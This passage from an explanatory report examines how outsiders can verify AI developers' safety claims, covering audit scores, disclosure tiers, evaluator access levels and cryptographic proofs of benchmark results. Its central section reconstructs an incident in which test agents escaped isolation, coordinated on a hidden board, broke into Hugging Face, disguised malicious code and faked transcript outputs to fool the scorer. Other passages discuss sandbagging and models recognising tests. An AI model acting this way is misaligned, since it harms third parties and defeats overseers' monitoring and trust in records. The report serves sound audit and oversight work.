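In their view, the claims with the most serious consequences are often the hardest to reproduce.

The invented developer at least has a clear limit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. If the invented policy ruled out only "severe" hacking ability, nobody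 could tell whether 12 solved tasks was under the limit.

Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, and a company may do more in practice than it has committed to. But outsiders can't hold it to those additional measures.

### How many claims outsiders can check

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined whether an outsider could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only the information released with each claim. On a six-field rubric designed for the audit, 13 claims (21 percent) were directly verifiable. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to the evaluation's context.

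The claim about hacking tasks could fail in all three ways. "Solved" might mean solved on the first attempt or on the best of ten attempts. The developer might not report how long the model was allowed to work on each task. Even with a complete description, an outsider may not have access to the tasks or the version of the model that was tested.

Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and its 21 percent figure is rough. By the formula for a benchmark's standard error, 13 out of 61 has a 95 percent range of about 11 to 32 percent. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because claims from the same document tend to share its strengths and weaknesses. A different rubric could also pass more or fewer claims. A claim that fails the rubric may still be true. In Zhao's terms, most of the failed claims are undecidable from the public record.

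A second count, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, applied a looser standard to 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and 24 reports from the HELM benchmark. On a three-point scale, 38.1 percent of the claims were well supported and 20.1 percent were unsubstantiated. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3 percent well supported and 28.1 percent unsubstantiated. These percentages aren't comparable with those from the first count, since a claim can be well supported without giving a reader enough information to repeat the test.

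Reports by outside evaluators have gaps too. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) say every evaluation report should explain who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were selected and paid, and who reviewed their work. They scored 20 reports, published by developers and outside evaluators between 2023 and 2025, from 0 to 2 on each point.

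The average score was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for selection and pay. Seven reports gave some information about access and three about selection or pay, and none covered either fully. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing. But without knowing what access the evaluators had, a reader can't tell whether the evaluators found no danger because there was none or because they had only three days with a heavily filtered model.

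### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 with unusually extensive evidence. It published a technical report and an updated risk assessment under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, also published evaluations.

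Vishwarupe and colleagues chose this release as an example because they know of no form of disclosure that is more cooperative. But key sections of the risk report remain redacted, and the capability results rely substantially on Anthropic's internal methods. The researchers conclude that third parties still cannot reproduce the claims that matter for safety.

How much an outsider can check depends on the kind of claim. Anyone with access to the same model version and settings can rerun a public benchmark. To repeat an internal test, they would also need Anthropic's test materials. Outsiders can follow the argument that the overall risk is acceptable only in the parts that aren't redacted. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers to receive private versions of its risk reports. Those reviewers can judge whether the passages hidden from the public support the conclusion, but reading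 the reports doesn't involve rerunning the tests.

Because AISI ran its own evaluation of the model's cyber capabilities, its work is closer to what ACM calls replication than to reproduction. If AISI and Anthropic reach the same finding, a bug in Anthropic's test software is unlikely to explain it. However, AISI's result can't confirm any particular figure Anthropic calculated, and it provides no evidence about biological weapons.

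Anthropic designed one evaluation with later checks in mind, using a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents that people had verified. The collection gives every run the same material, whereas a model that searches the live web may find different pages a month later. To repeat the test, an outsider still needs the collection, the questions and the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues take such examples as evidence that reproducibility is possible but remains optional.

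### Matching the claim to the evidence

To change this, they propose new rules for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors would list every safety claim in their paper and assign it to one of three tiers.

| Tier | Who gets the materials | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone gets the prompts, code, grading rules and version identifiers | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
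| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors; the public gets a summary and the reasons for secrecy | A strong conclusion with stated limits |
| Restricted | Nobody outside; the authors explain why | Background information, but not a decision to release |

Public disclosure is the default, and reviewers can challenge the authors' choice of tier. Each claim also needs a scope statement that identifies the version tested, the test environment, the safeguards that were running and the main uncertainties. Authors who refuse to move a claim to the right tier would have to weaken its wording, and those who claim secrecy in bad faith could have their paper rejected.

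Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the rules with an invented paper about a model, Frontier-7B. Its main claim is that safety training keeps the model below a set level of "uplift", the extra help it gives someone trying to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The evidence is a set of 2,400 prompts that are too dangerous to publish, so a panel receives them in confidence, along with the judge model's instructions, the threshold and its rationale, the score for each prompt, and a hash of the model.

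The invented panel considers the claim adequately supported but has three reservations. The judge disagreed with most human graders on about 8 percent of a 200-prompt sample, and the authors did not include this error in their threshold calculation. They also did not test the model as an agent with software tools, or check whether it behaved differently because it recognised the test.

The judge's errors could overturn the claim. If it was wrong on 8 percent of all 2,400 prompts, it made 192 errors. Suppose the limit was 120 harmful replies and the judge counted 72. If every error was a missed harmful reply, the true number would be 264. The panel could check this by regrading more replies, but someone who read only the public summary could not.

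Another claim in the invented paper is that training changed the refusal rate on a published set of weapons prompts from 71 to 94 percent. This claim is fully public, so anyone could rerun the test. The example says the training method "reduces" the refusal rate, although the rate rises. The last claim, that 90 days of monitoring suggested no increase in incidents, is in the restricted tier and may appear only as context.

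A pilot of the confidential panel would take at most five papers per round and spend 40 to 60 hours on each. With five to seven members, each person would spend roughly 6 to 12 hours per paper. They could inspect logs and regrade a sample, but probably not repeat a large evaluation.

The rules would also cover only papers submitted to the conference, so a developer could still publish a system card on its own website without assigning any claim to a tier. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that developers submit important work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it legitimacy. That may be a good reason to submit a new training method, but a developer doesn't need a conference's approval to release a model. The tiers would affect system cards only if developers or regulators adopted them too.

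### What access lets an evaluator recompute

Another way to strengthen the evidence is to give outside evaluators better access. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what this means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

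- **AL1**: evaluators have black-box access to the model and minimal information about it. This might suit a minor update.
- **AL2**: they can also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible tokens, and receive substantial information. This might suit a model with much greater capabilities than the last.
- **AL3**: they have full access to the internal workings, can train the model further, and receive comprehensive information. This might suit a step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the evaluators' results.

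The researchers interpret these levels as matching the Code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They expect the standards to change.

With AL1, an evaluator could test the invented model on the evaluator's own hacking tasks but could not check the developer's reported score of 12 out of 40. With AL2, the evaluator could compare its results with the developer's internal ones, and rerun the 40 tasks if the developer supplied them. With AL3, it could train the model to hack and see whether the score of 12 understated what the model could do.

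Evaluators also need enough time. AISI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some arrangements allow more than 20 working days. To repeat a test later, an evaluator needs access to the same version even after the developer has replaced it. Without that access, an update to the model can make old results impossible to reproduce, as happened with the Perspective API.

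Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, look beyond individual tests to the whole company. A developer may have a well-protected public model and a much riskier one for internal use, or change a safety filter the day after an audit. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do | What may still go undetected |
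|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions, with safety filters on or off; limited internal information; the company's written statements | Run its own tests for dangerous capabilities | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, at least months | Partial access to the models' internal workings; samples of training and testing logs; decision records; staff interviews | Rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations; confirm that the audited model is the one in use | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
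| AAL-3, several years | Full access to all models, training data and detailed logs; authority to examine any decision | Recheck any evaluation; monitor changes continuously | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
| AAL-4, continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the company's computers; surprise inspections; several independent audit teams | Verify results even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors | Evasion methods that nobody has anticipated |

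The authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. Their cost estimates, which are very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. In January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if major investments began soon.

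AAL-2 is the lowest of these levels at which the auditor reruns the company's own tests. Suppose the developer has reported 40 evaluations, 4 of which contain serious mistakes, and the auditor reruns 8 chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes none of the 4 faulty evaluations is about 39 percent. If the company chooses the 8, the chance may be much higher. An auditor who concludes "we reproduced the evaluations we sampled" should also report how many they sampled and who chose them.

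The two scales define black-box access differently. Brundage and colleagues use the term for the access an AAL-1 auditor gets, which includes the model's numerical scores for possible tokens. Charnock and colleagues class similar data as grey-box access, which belongs to AL2. A report that mentions only "black-box access" therefore leaves it unclear whether evaluators saw such scores, so evaluators should list exactly what they could see.

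### The case against full disclosure

Anyone could check the hacking result if the developer published the tasks, the logs and the model. But materials that test for dangerous knowledge, such as prompts and answers about biological weapons, may help someone who wants to cause harm. Evaluators with expanded access could also misuse it, since they may receive a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests.

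Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that independent experts can examine such material without publishing it, as medical ethics boards do with patient data. Choosing those experts is difficult, because few people are qualified and some have ties to the companies they would be checking. The proposed panel would exclude academics who had received funding from a leading AI developer in the past two years, and members would withdraw from a case if they had written a paper with the submitting authors in the past five years.

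Even harmless test questions can lose their value once they are public, because later models may memorise the answers or find them online. A developer could publish old questions after it stops using them, but that wouldn't help anyone check the current result. Evaluators also often want to hide their tests from developers so that nobody can prepare a model for them. Brundage and colleagues propose secure environments in which evaluators can run tests unobserved and developers can prevent leaks. Anthropic and AISI have tried software for this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

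Trade secrets are another reason for caution. The probabilities a model assigns to tokens can reveal details of its size and design. An evaluator who works for several developers might also accidentally pass knowledge between them. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms, which other industries already use. They also recommend that each developer appoint one person to coordinate the evaluation, because these safeguards take staff time.

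A reading room can protect secrets, but access to one may not be enough to reproduce a result. In Houston, the teachers' expert saw SAS's code but could not recompute the scores. To repeat a test, an evaluator has to be able to run the model on the test materials, not just look at them.

Auditors are starting to get deeper access. AVERI, the auditing organisation where Brundage works, audited Google DeepMind using a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that limits what each side can see. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI took no payment for the audit. It refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts credits for using models from several of them, including Google DeepMind.

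### What a faithful rerun can miss

Even an evaluator with full access can repeat a test exactly and still get a misleading result. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks evaluators to specify whether they are measuring the most a model can do, comparing models under equal conditions, or testing safeguards against an attack. Each purpose requires a different set-up. Evaluators should also report how much time and money the test took.

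Whether a model passes can depend on its token budget alone. In one AISI test of hacking ability, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. If the invented model solved 59 percent more tasks with a larger budget, its total would rise from 12 to 19, one below the developer's limit. Rerunning the test with the original budget would give 12 again. OpenAI advises evaluators to call a result a lower bound if more resources would probably raise it.

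Cheating inflates scores, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers excluded successes that relied on shortcuts. OpenAI therefore wants evaluators to look for shortcuts, refusals, memorised answers and broken tasks, and to report how these affected the score.

The company has an interest in how others test its models, and it asks evaluators to include at least one run with Codex, its own software for AI agents. Better agent software can make a model look both more capable and more dangerous, so it isn't clear which results would serve the company's interest. The guidance doesn't cover who selects and pays the evaluators, which is one of the topics Staufer and colleagues found the least information about.

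A model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. Suppose a model gives 10 harmful replies to 1,000 requests when it recognises a test, and 100 when it doesn't. If it recognises the test every time, each rerun will produce about 10. The result is reproducible, but it understates the rate of harmful replies in ordinary use by a factor of ten.

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. Apollo gave the model a reason to sandbag by suggesting that high scores might lead the developer to block its release or train the ability out of it. GPT-5.5 still scored 100 percent on two versions of one test and 99.6 percent on another.

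Apollo also read the model's reasoning traces, the text it writes while working towards an answer. Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model thought someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 52 percent of the samples from the sandbagging test and 0 percent of the comparison samples. The high scores are reassuring, but the model may have answered honestly because it recognised a test of honesty. Reading the traces can't settle whether this happened, because a model might recognise a test without saying so in its trace.

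An auditor can see this evidence only if the developer provides the reasoning traces as well as the answers. OpenAI has made them available for evaluations by METR and Apollo since GPT-5. An AAL-2 auditor would also use partial access to the model's internal workings to investigate sandbagging. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Position* that tests of behaviour alone cannot verify that a model has no hidden objectives, because they show only what it does under observation. Publishing every prompt and log would not remove that limit.

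## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026, reconstructed from logs

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It ran tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from each other and from the internet. Some reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face and took private data and code. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

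Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which the security company CrowdStrike helped to validate. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two METR employees and a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It reconstructs what the agents did and why. The three had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing, but both accounts depend mainly on OpenAI's logs.

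### Logs that nobody read in time

The agents used an internal OpenAI server as an improvised message board to communicate with each other. OpenAI's timeline shows that the evidence existed early.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first known message on the board. |
| About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using the board, and cases of forbidden internet access. |
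| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to ExploitGym agents and find the board, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After the server fails, responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it. OpenAI takes it offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests with a rebuilt server. The agents start a new board the next day. |
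| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether its own data is affected. |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads to ExploitGym, and OpenAI starts shutting the test down. |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents probably attacked Hugging Face. |

Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim on 17 July, OpenAI's server already held thousands of messages about the attack.

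The two companies solved the case by comparing records. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its side. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in and had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its investigation.

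Longer storage would not have helped, because only three and a half months passed between the first message and the published reports, less than the six-month minimum that the EU's AI Act sets for logs of high-risk systems. OpenAI had the records but was not systematically reading the agents' reasoning text in these tests, because it had focused that monitoring on internal coding work. Reading alone was not enough either, since the test continued after responders found the message board on 27 June. OpenAI says the incident-response leaders still did not know of the board or understand what it meant in early July.

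OpenAI says the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An outsider could check this by running the system on the stored transcripts, but would also need to know how often it raises false alarms, which OpenAI does not report. If it raises hundreds a day, staff might have dismissed this alert too. Under new rules that address this problem, OpenAI expects teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

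### What the outside investigators received

On 29 July, Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate. The questions covered which models took part, their instructions, actions and reasoning, whether they collaborated or concealed anything, and whether the benchmark contributed to the incident. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded the safeguards, the extent of the damage and OpenAI's own response, so the investigators could not examine why nobody had acted on the earlier alerts.

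They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers. They could ask for data but not retrieve it themselves, and they could not question the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. This access was closer to the log samples and staff interviews of AAL-2 than to black-box testing, though it covered only one incident.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while their private version had more than 100. They state that they disclose any other removal that was important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The investigators also admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions,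 but they stand by their findings.

The reconstruction used two sets of records. OpenAI had copied the message board on 20 July, and about 1.2 million entries in the copy looked like agents' communication. OpenAI also supplied about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning text. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which the investigators needed to work out which agents had influenced which others. They estimated these from moments when an agent saw the time. They tested the method by hiding known times and estimating each one from the known times around it. The typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of about 139,000 estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. Estimates are probably less accurate in stretches where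 the agent rarely saw the time.

### Testing whether the transcripts were complete

On their second visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To estimate how much was missing, they took random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They could trace 3 of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced 6, then repeated the test on about 300 messages and concluded that the set of transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity.

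OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. The selection rule was now simply every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address. The investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages and linked nearly all the others to an agent, though their table of results adds up to 101. The formula for a benchmark's standard error gives 93 out of 100 a 95 percent confidence interval of about 88 to 98 percent.

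Like comparing a lender's log with a separate web portal, the test uses one record to find gaps in another. A message on the board with no matching transcript shows that a transcript is missing, but the test cannot detect agents that never used the board. Agents also communicated through other services, though the investigators think this was a small share of their communication.

The larger set changed the findings. Only on the third visit did the investigators discover that agents had faked parts of their own transcripts.

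### How they counted

The report's three main figures each come from a different method: roughly 1,200 agents, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents taking part in the attack.

Text-matching rules sorted the board's messages into types. Readers can add up the published counts for 7 to 13 July to get the total.

| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
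| Results | 6,716 |
| Coordination | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Total | 75,449 |

The agents had split most files into many pieces, so the 1.2 million entries represent only about 75,000 items. About 75,000 other entries matched none of the rules. Most of these were probably pieces of files, so the total is more likely too low than too high.

The figure of 1,200 agents is close to the number of transcripts that contained the board's address, which was 1,196. The 1,200 may include agents that read messages but posted none.

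The figure of 700 is the least certain because it required judgment. GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript and flagged agents that had attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped prepare the attack, so some of the 700 agents may never have touched Hugging Face's systems. Wijk and colleagues give no error rate for this count.

### A model that had taken part in the attack

No person could have read all the transcripts in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search them twelve times, once for each of twelve behaviours, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. The model rated the passages it found, and other AI agents followed up on the highest-rated ones and on random samples. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read selected passages and messages themselves but often had to rely on the summaries.

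Some summaries were wrong. One AI agent missed a large amount of data when it drew a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it as routine diagnostics, GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

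GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack, and 122 of the 1,196 transcripts were its own. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that it had lied to them, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. A second search with another developer's model, or human labels for a random sample of transcripts, would have helped measure its errors. Either check would require the transcripts, which remain with OpenAI.

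### Records that the agents altered

At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contain a faked action or result. In one, the agent appears to run a command that prints "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST" because the computer ran a different, hidden command. The agents did this to fool the program that scored their work, which they believed would read their transcripts.

All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests. A plausible fake output would have been much harder to spot, though the preparations for it would still appear earlier in the transcript. The search also missed some fakes the investigators knew about from other evidence, so 96 is a minimum.

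OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation attempts it observed on these records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues say the fakes appear in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a separate log, but neither report explains whether they do. An auditor would have to ask OpenAI which records the graders and monitors each use, and compare those records with the transcripts.

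Other records were lost rather than faked. Agents' computers sometimes reset to an earlier state, which erased recent activity from both the transcript and the agent's memory, but messages already on the board survived. One agent later found messages in its own name and noted that it did not remember sending them. The investigators estimate that these resets removed 3 to 4 percent of the activity of agents that had found the board.

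The board's contents could also have changed before anyone copied them. Agents gained wide control of OpenAI's systems on 19 July, a day before OpenAI made the copy. The investigators consider major edits unlikely but cannot rule them out.

### Why did the agents attack?

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's report also describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. But Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it.

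They had an AI agent classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruits. An agent could have several motives:

- 97 wanted information about the scoring program or access to it.
- 89 wanted solutions, or records of other agents' attempts.
- 66 wanted credentials or shared infrastructure.
- 44 were exploring in the hope of finding something useful.
- 25 were following an assignment from another agent or taking a share of divided work.
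- 21 wanted to help other agents.

These counts barely help distinguish between the two explanations. When the AI agent had to pick one main motive, it chose the scoring program in about 60 percent of cases and solutions or other agents' attempts in about 30 percent. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. The categories also overlap, because a record of an earlier attempt might reveal both a solution and how the program scored it.

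Better evidence comes from what the agents already knew. Each ExploitGym task hides a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that the agent has hacked its target. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without hacking anything. But they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they did not submit the ones they had calculated. An answer key would therefore have helped these agents much less than details of the scoring.

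The agents were mistaken, since OpenAI had not set up any such check. Explaining why they studied the scoring therefore requires reading their messages and reasoning, which record what they believed, as well as examining the test software.

OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. Some of these were probably impossible, so they had no legitimate solution to steal.

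The agent that prompted the search for a way into Hugging Face, however, was interested in a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at similar tasks. Agents later downloaded private benchmark files too. The 100 sampled agents joined after the attack had begun, so their reasons may differ from those of the agents that started it. Some agents had no clear plan. One of the attack's main coordinators reasoned that other agents' logs might contain something new even if everything else failed. The evidence favours the investigators' explanation for most of the agents that joined, but the 700 agents may have had different motives.

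### Reasoning text as evidence

The agents had little apparent reason to falsify their reasoning, because they seem to have assumed that the scoring program would not see it. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" They worked hard to doctor the record of their actions, but a search for agents manipulating their reasoning to fool the program found none.

What an agent wrote is also more convincing when another record confirms it. In one case, two agents' reasoning matched the messages between them. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent. A second agent reasoned that this would be unwanted contact and posted a veto. The first then noted in its reasoning that it should not send the email.

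An agent's explicit statements are strong evidence of what it had considered. Several agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. This makes it hard to argue that all the agents misunderstood their instructions.

The absence of a statement from the agents' reasoning proves much less than its presence. The searches found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that alerted anyone. They also found very little reasoning about hiding from people. But agents did give malicious changes labels that made them look harmless, and those labels are evidence of deception whether or not the agents wrote down an intention to deceive. An auditor who read only the reasoning text could miss that deception.

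The text can also be hard to understand because agents wrote in fragments and used private names for each other and their projects. Wijk and colleagues mark several phrases whose meaning they could only guess. Because of OpenAI's limit on excerpts, readers see many passages only in paraphrase and cannot judge the guesses.

### Reconstructing the attack and running it again

Repeating the attack is impossible as well as undesirable. OpenAI has locked away the main model and rebuilt the systems involved, and Hugging Face has cut off the agents' access. Even if everything were restored, thousands of agents reacting to each other would probably act differently.

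The analysis can be repeated because it needs only the stored records. OpenAI repeated it on a larger sample to test whether the first transcripts were complete. A second team could recount the agents that took part, or reclassify their motives, if OpenAI kept the transcripts and granted access. For now, readers can use the published categories to recompute the number of messages but not the count of 700 attackers.

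After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often agents doing ExploitGym tasks try to compromise systems outside their task. In preliminary results, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI's customers use. Such a test can support or weaken claims about future risk, but it can't show what any agent did in July.

The reconstruction also does not establish where the behaviour came from, because Wijk and colleagues did not examine training. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that the main model increasingly probed its surroundings during part of its training and was sometimes rewarded for it. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour to specific training runs and assess whether the developer's fixes address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation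 could take weeks or months.

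## Proving a result without handing over the model

The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had to work from records that OpenAI selected and supplied. An auditor checking a benchmark score is in a similar position if the developer keeps the model's weights secret. The developer may say its model answered 190 of 198 questions correctly, but it could have invented the number, tested a stronger model or edited the answers. Cryptography and special hardware can rule out much of such deception without requiring the developer to share the weights.

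### Fixing a rule in advance

Lena, the invented loan applicant, could detect the wrong weight (15 instead of 10) only if the lender had fixed its formula in advance. A lender can do this with a hash commitment. Before scoring anyone, it writes its weights and threshold into a file, adds a long random number, and publishes the file's hash. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, and nobody can feasibly produce a different file with the same hash. Without the random number, a competitor could hash likely sets of weights until one matched. If Lena sues, the lender shows the file to the court, which computes its hash and compares it with the published one. A file with 15 in place of 10 would give a different hash.

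The commitment fixes the formula but doesn't show that the program followed it. The lender can show this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

A toy example shows how someone can check a sum without seeing the weights. A lender adds 10 points for each missed payment and 3 for each open loan, and wants to keep both weights secret. It commits to them by raising 2 to the power of each weight and publishing only the remainder after division by 101. For 2¹⁰ the remainder is 14, and for 2³ it is 8. An applicant with two missed payments and four loans scores 10 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 32. The checker, who knows only 14 and 8, compares two remainders:

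14² × 8⁴ leaves 68

2³² leaves 68

They match because multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents. If the lender had reported 37, the checker would have got 55 for 2³⁷ and known that the score did not come from the committed weights. With numbers this small, anyone could find the weights by trial and error, so the example is not a true zero-knowledge proof. Real systems use far larger numbers and mix in random ones.

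*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016; final version 2017), a law review article, proposes using such tools for decisions about loans, visas and tax audits. An agency commits to its rule before it decides any cases, then proves for each decision that the committed rule gives that result. A tax office could show that it applied one rule to everyone without telling tax cheats how to avoid an audit. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, a talk on the same protocol, describes the resulting records as audit logs whose integrity the public can verify. Kroll, Huey and colleagues' blog post, *accountable algorithms* (2016), also recommends thinking in terms of "invariants", facts about a program that hold for every input. A lender might prove that an extra year in a job never raises anyone's score.

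With this method, Lena's lender could not produce a valid proof if it had committed to a weight of 10 and used 15. But it could still prove the score of 43 that resulted from the clerk's typing error, or any score from a formula that was already wrong when the lender committed to it. Kim (2017) similarly argued in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes and not in the code, and that rules fixed in advance therefore cannot guarantee an unbiased result.

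### Proving a benchmark score

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied commitments and proofs to AI evaluations. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the person who made it. The process has four steps:

1. The developer translates the model into a list of arithmetic conditions that its calculations must satisfy. From this it generates a proving key for making proofs and a verification key for checking them.
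2. It runs the model on the test questions and stores the answers.
3. For each answer, it proves that a model whose weights have a certain hash produces this answer to this question. The question, answer and hash are public, but the weights are not.
4. It publishes the proofs. The auditor checks each one, confirms that the hash is always the same, and counts the correct answers.

Publishing every answer might help a competitor train a copy of the model. The developer can instead make a further proof that covers the whole test and reveals only the score. But then an auditor can't use the answers to look for other problems, such as a higher error rate for one group of people in a face-recognition model.

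Checking is quick, but making the proofs is slow.

| Model | Parameters | Time to make one proof | Time to check it | Size of proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 3,600 | 0.3 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 14 MB |
| LSTM, an older type of language model | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 0.10 seconds | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 219 GB |

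Proving time depends on how many operations the model performs, so nanoGPT takes much longer than an image generator with four times as many parameters. A language model also needs a separate proof for each token. Even if every answer were a single token, proving nanoGPT's results on 198 questions would take more than six days on one machine. South and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out the most advanced models.

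They also worry that a developer might publish the results of a carefully trained safe model and then serve customers a different one that performs better. Users can therefore challenge a reply, and the developer must prove that the model with the published hash produces it. If a developer secretly uses another model for 5 percent of requests and a user challenges 20 replies at random, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one came from the other model. Even then, the challenge fails to expose the swap if both models would have given the same reply, because the proof doesn't show which model produced the reply at the time.

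The method also relies on a one-off set-up in which many people contribute secret random numbers. The proofs are secure as long as at least one contributor deleted theirs.

### Proofs for larger models

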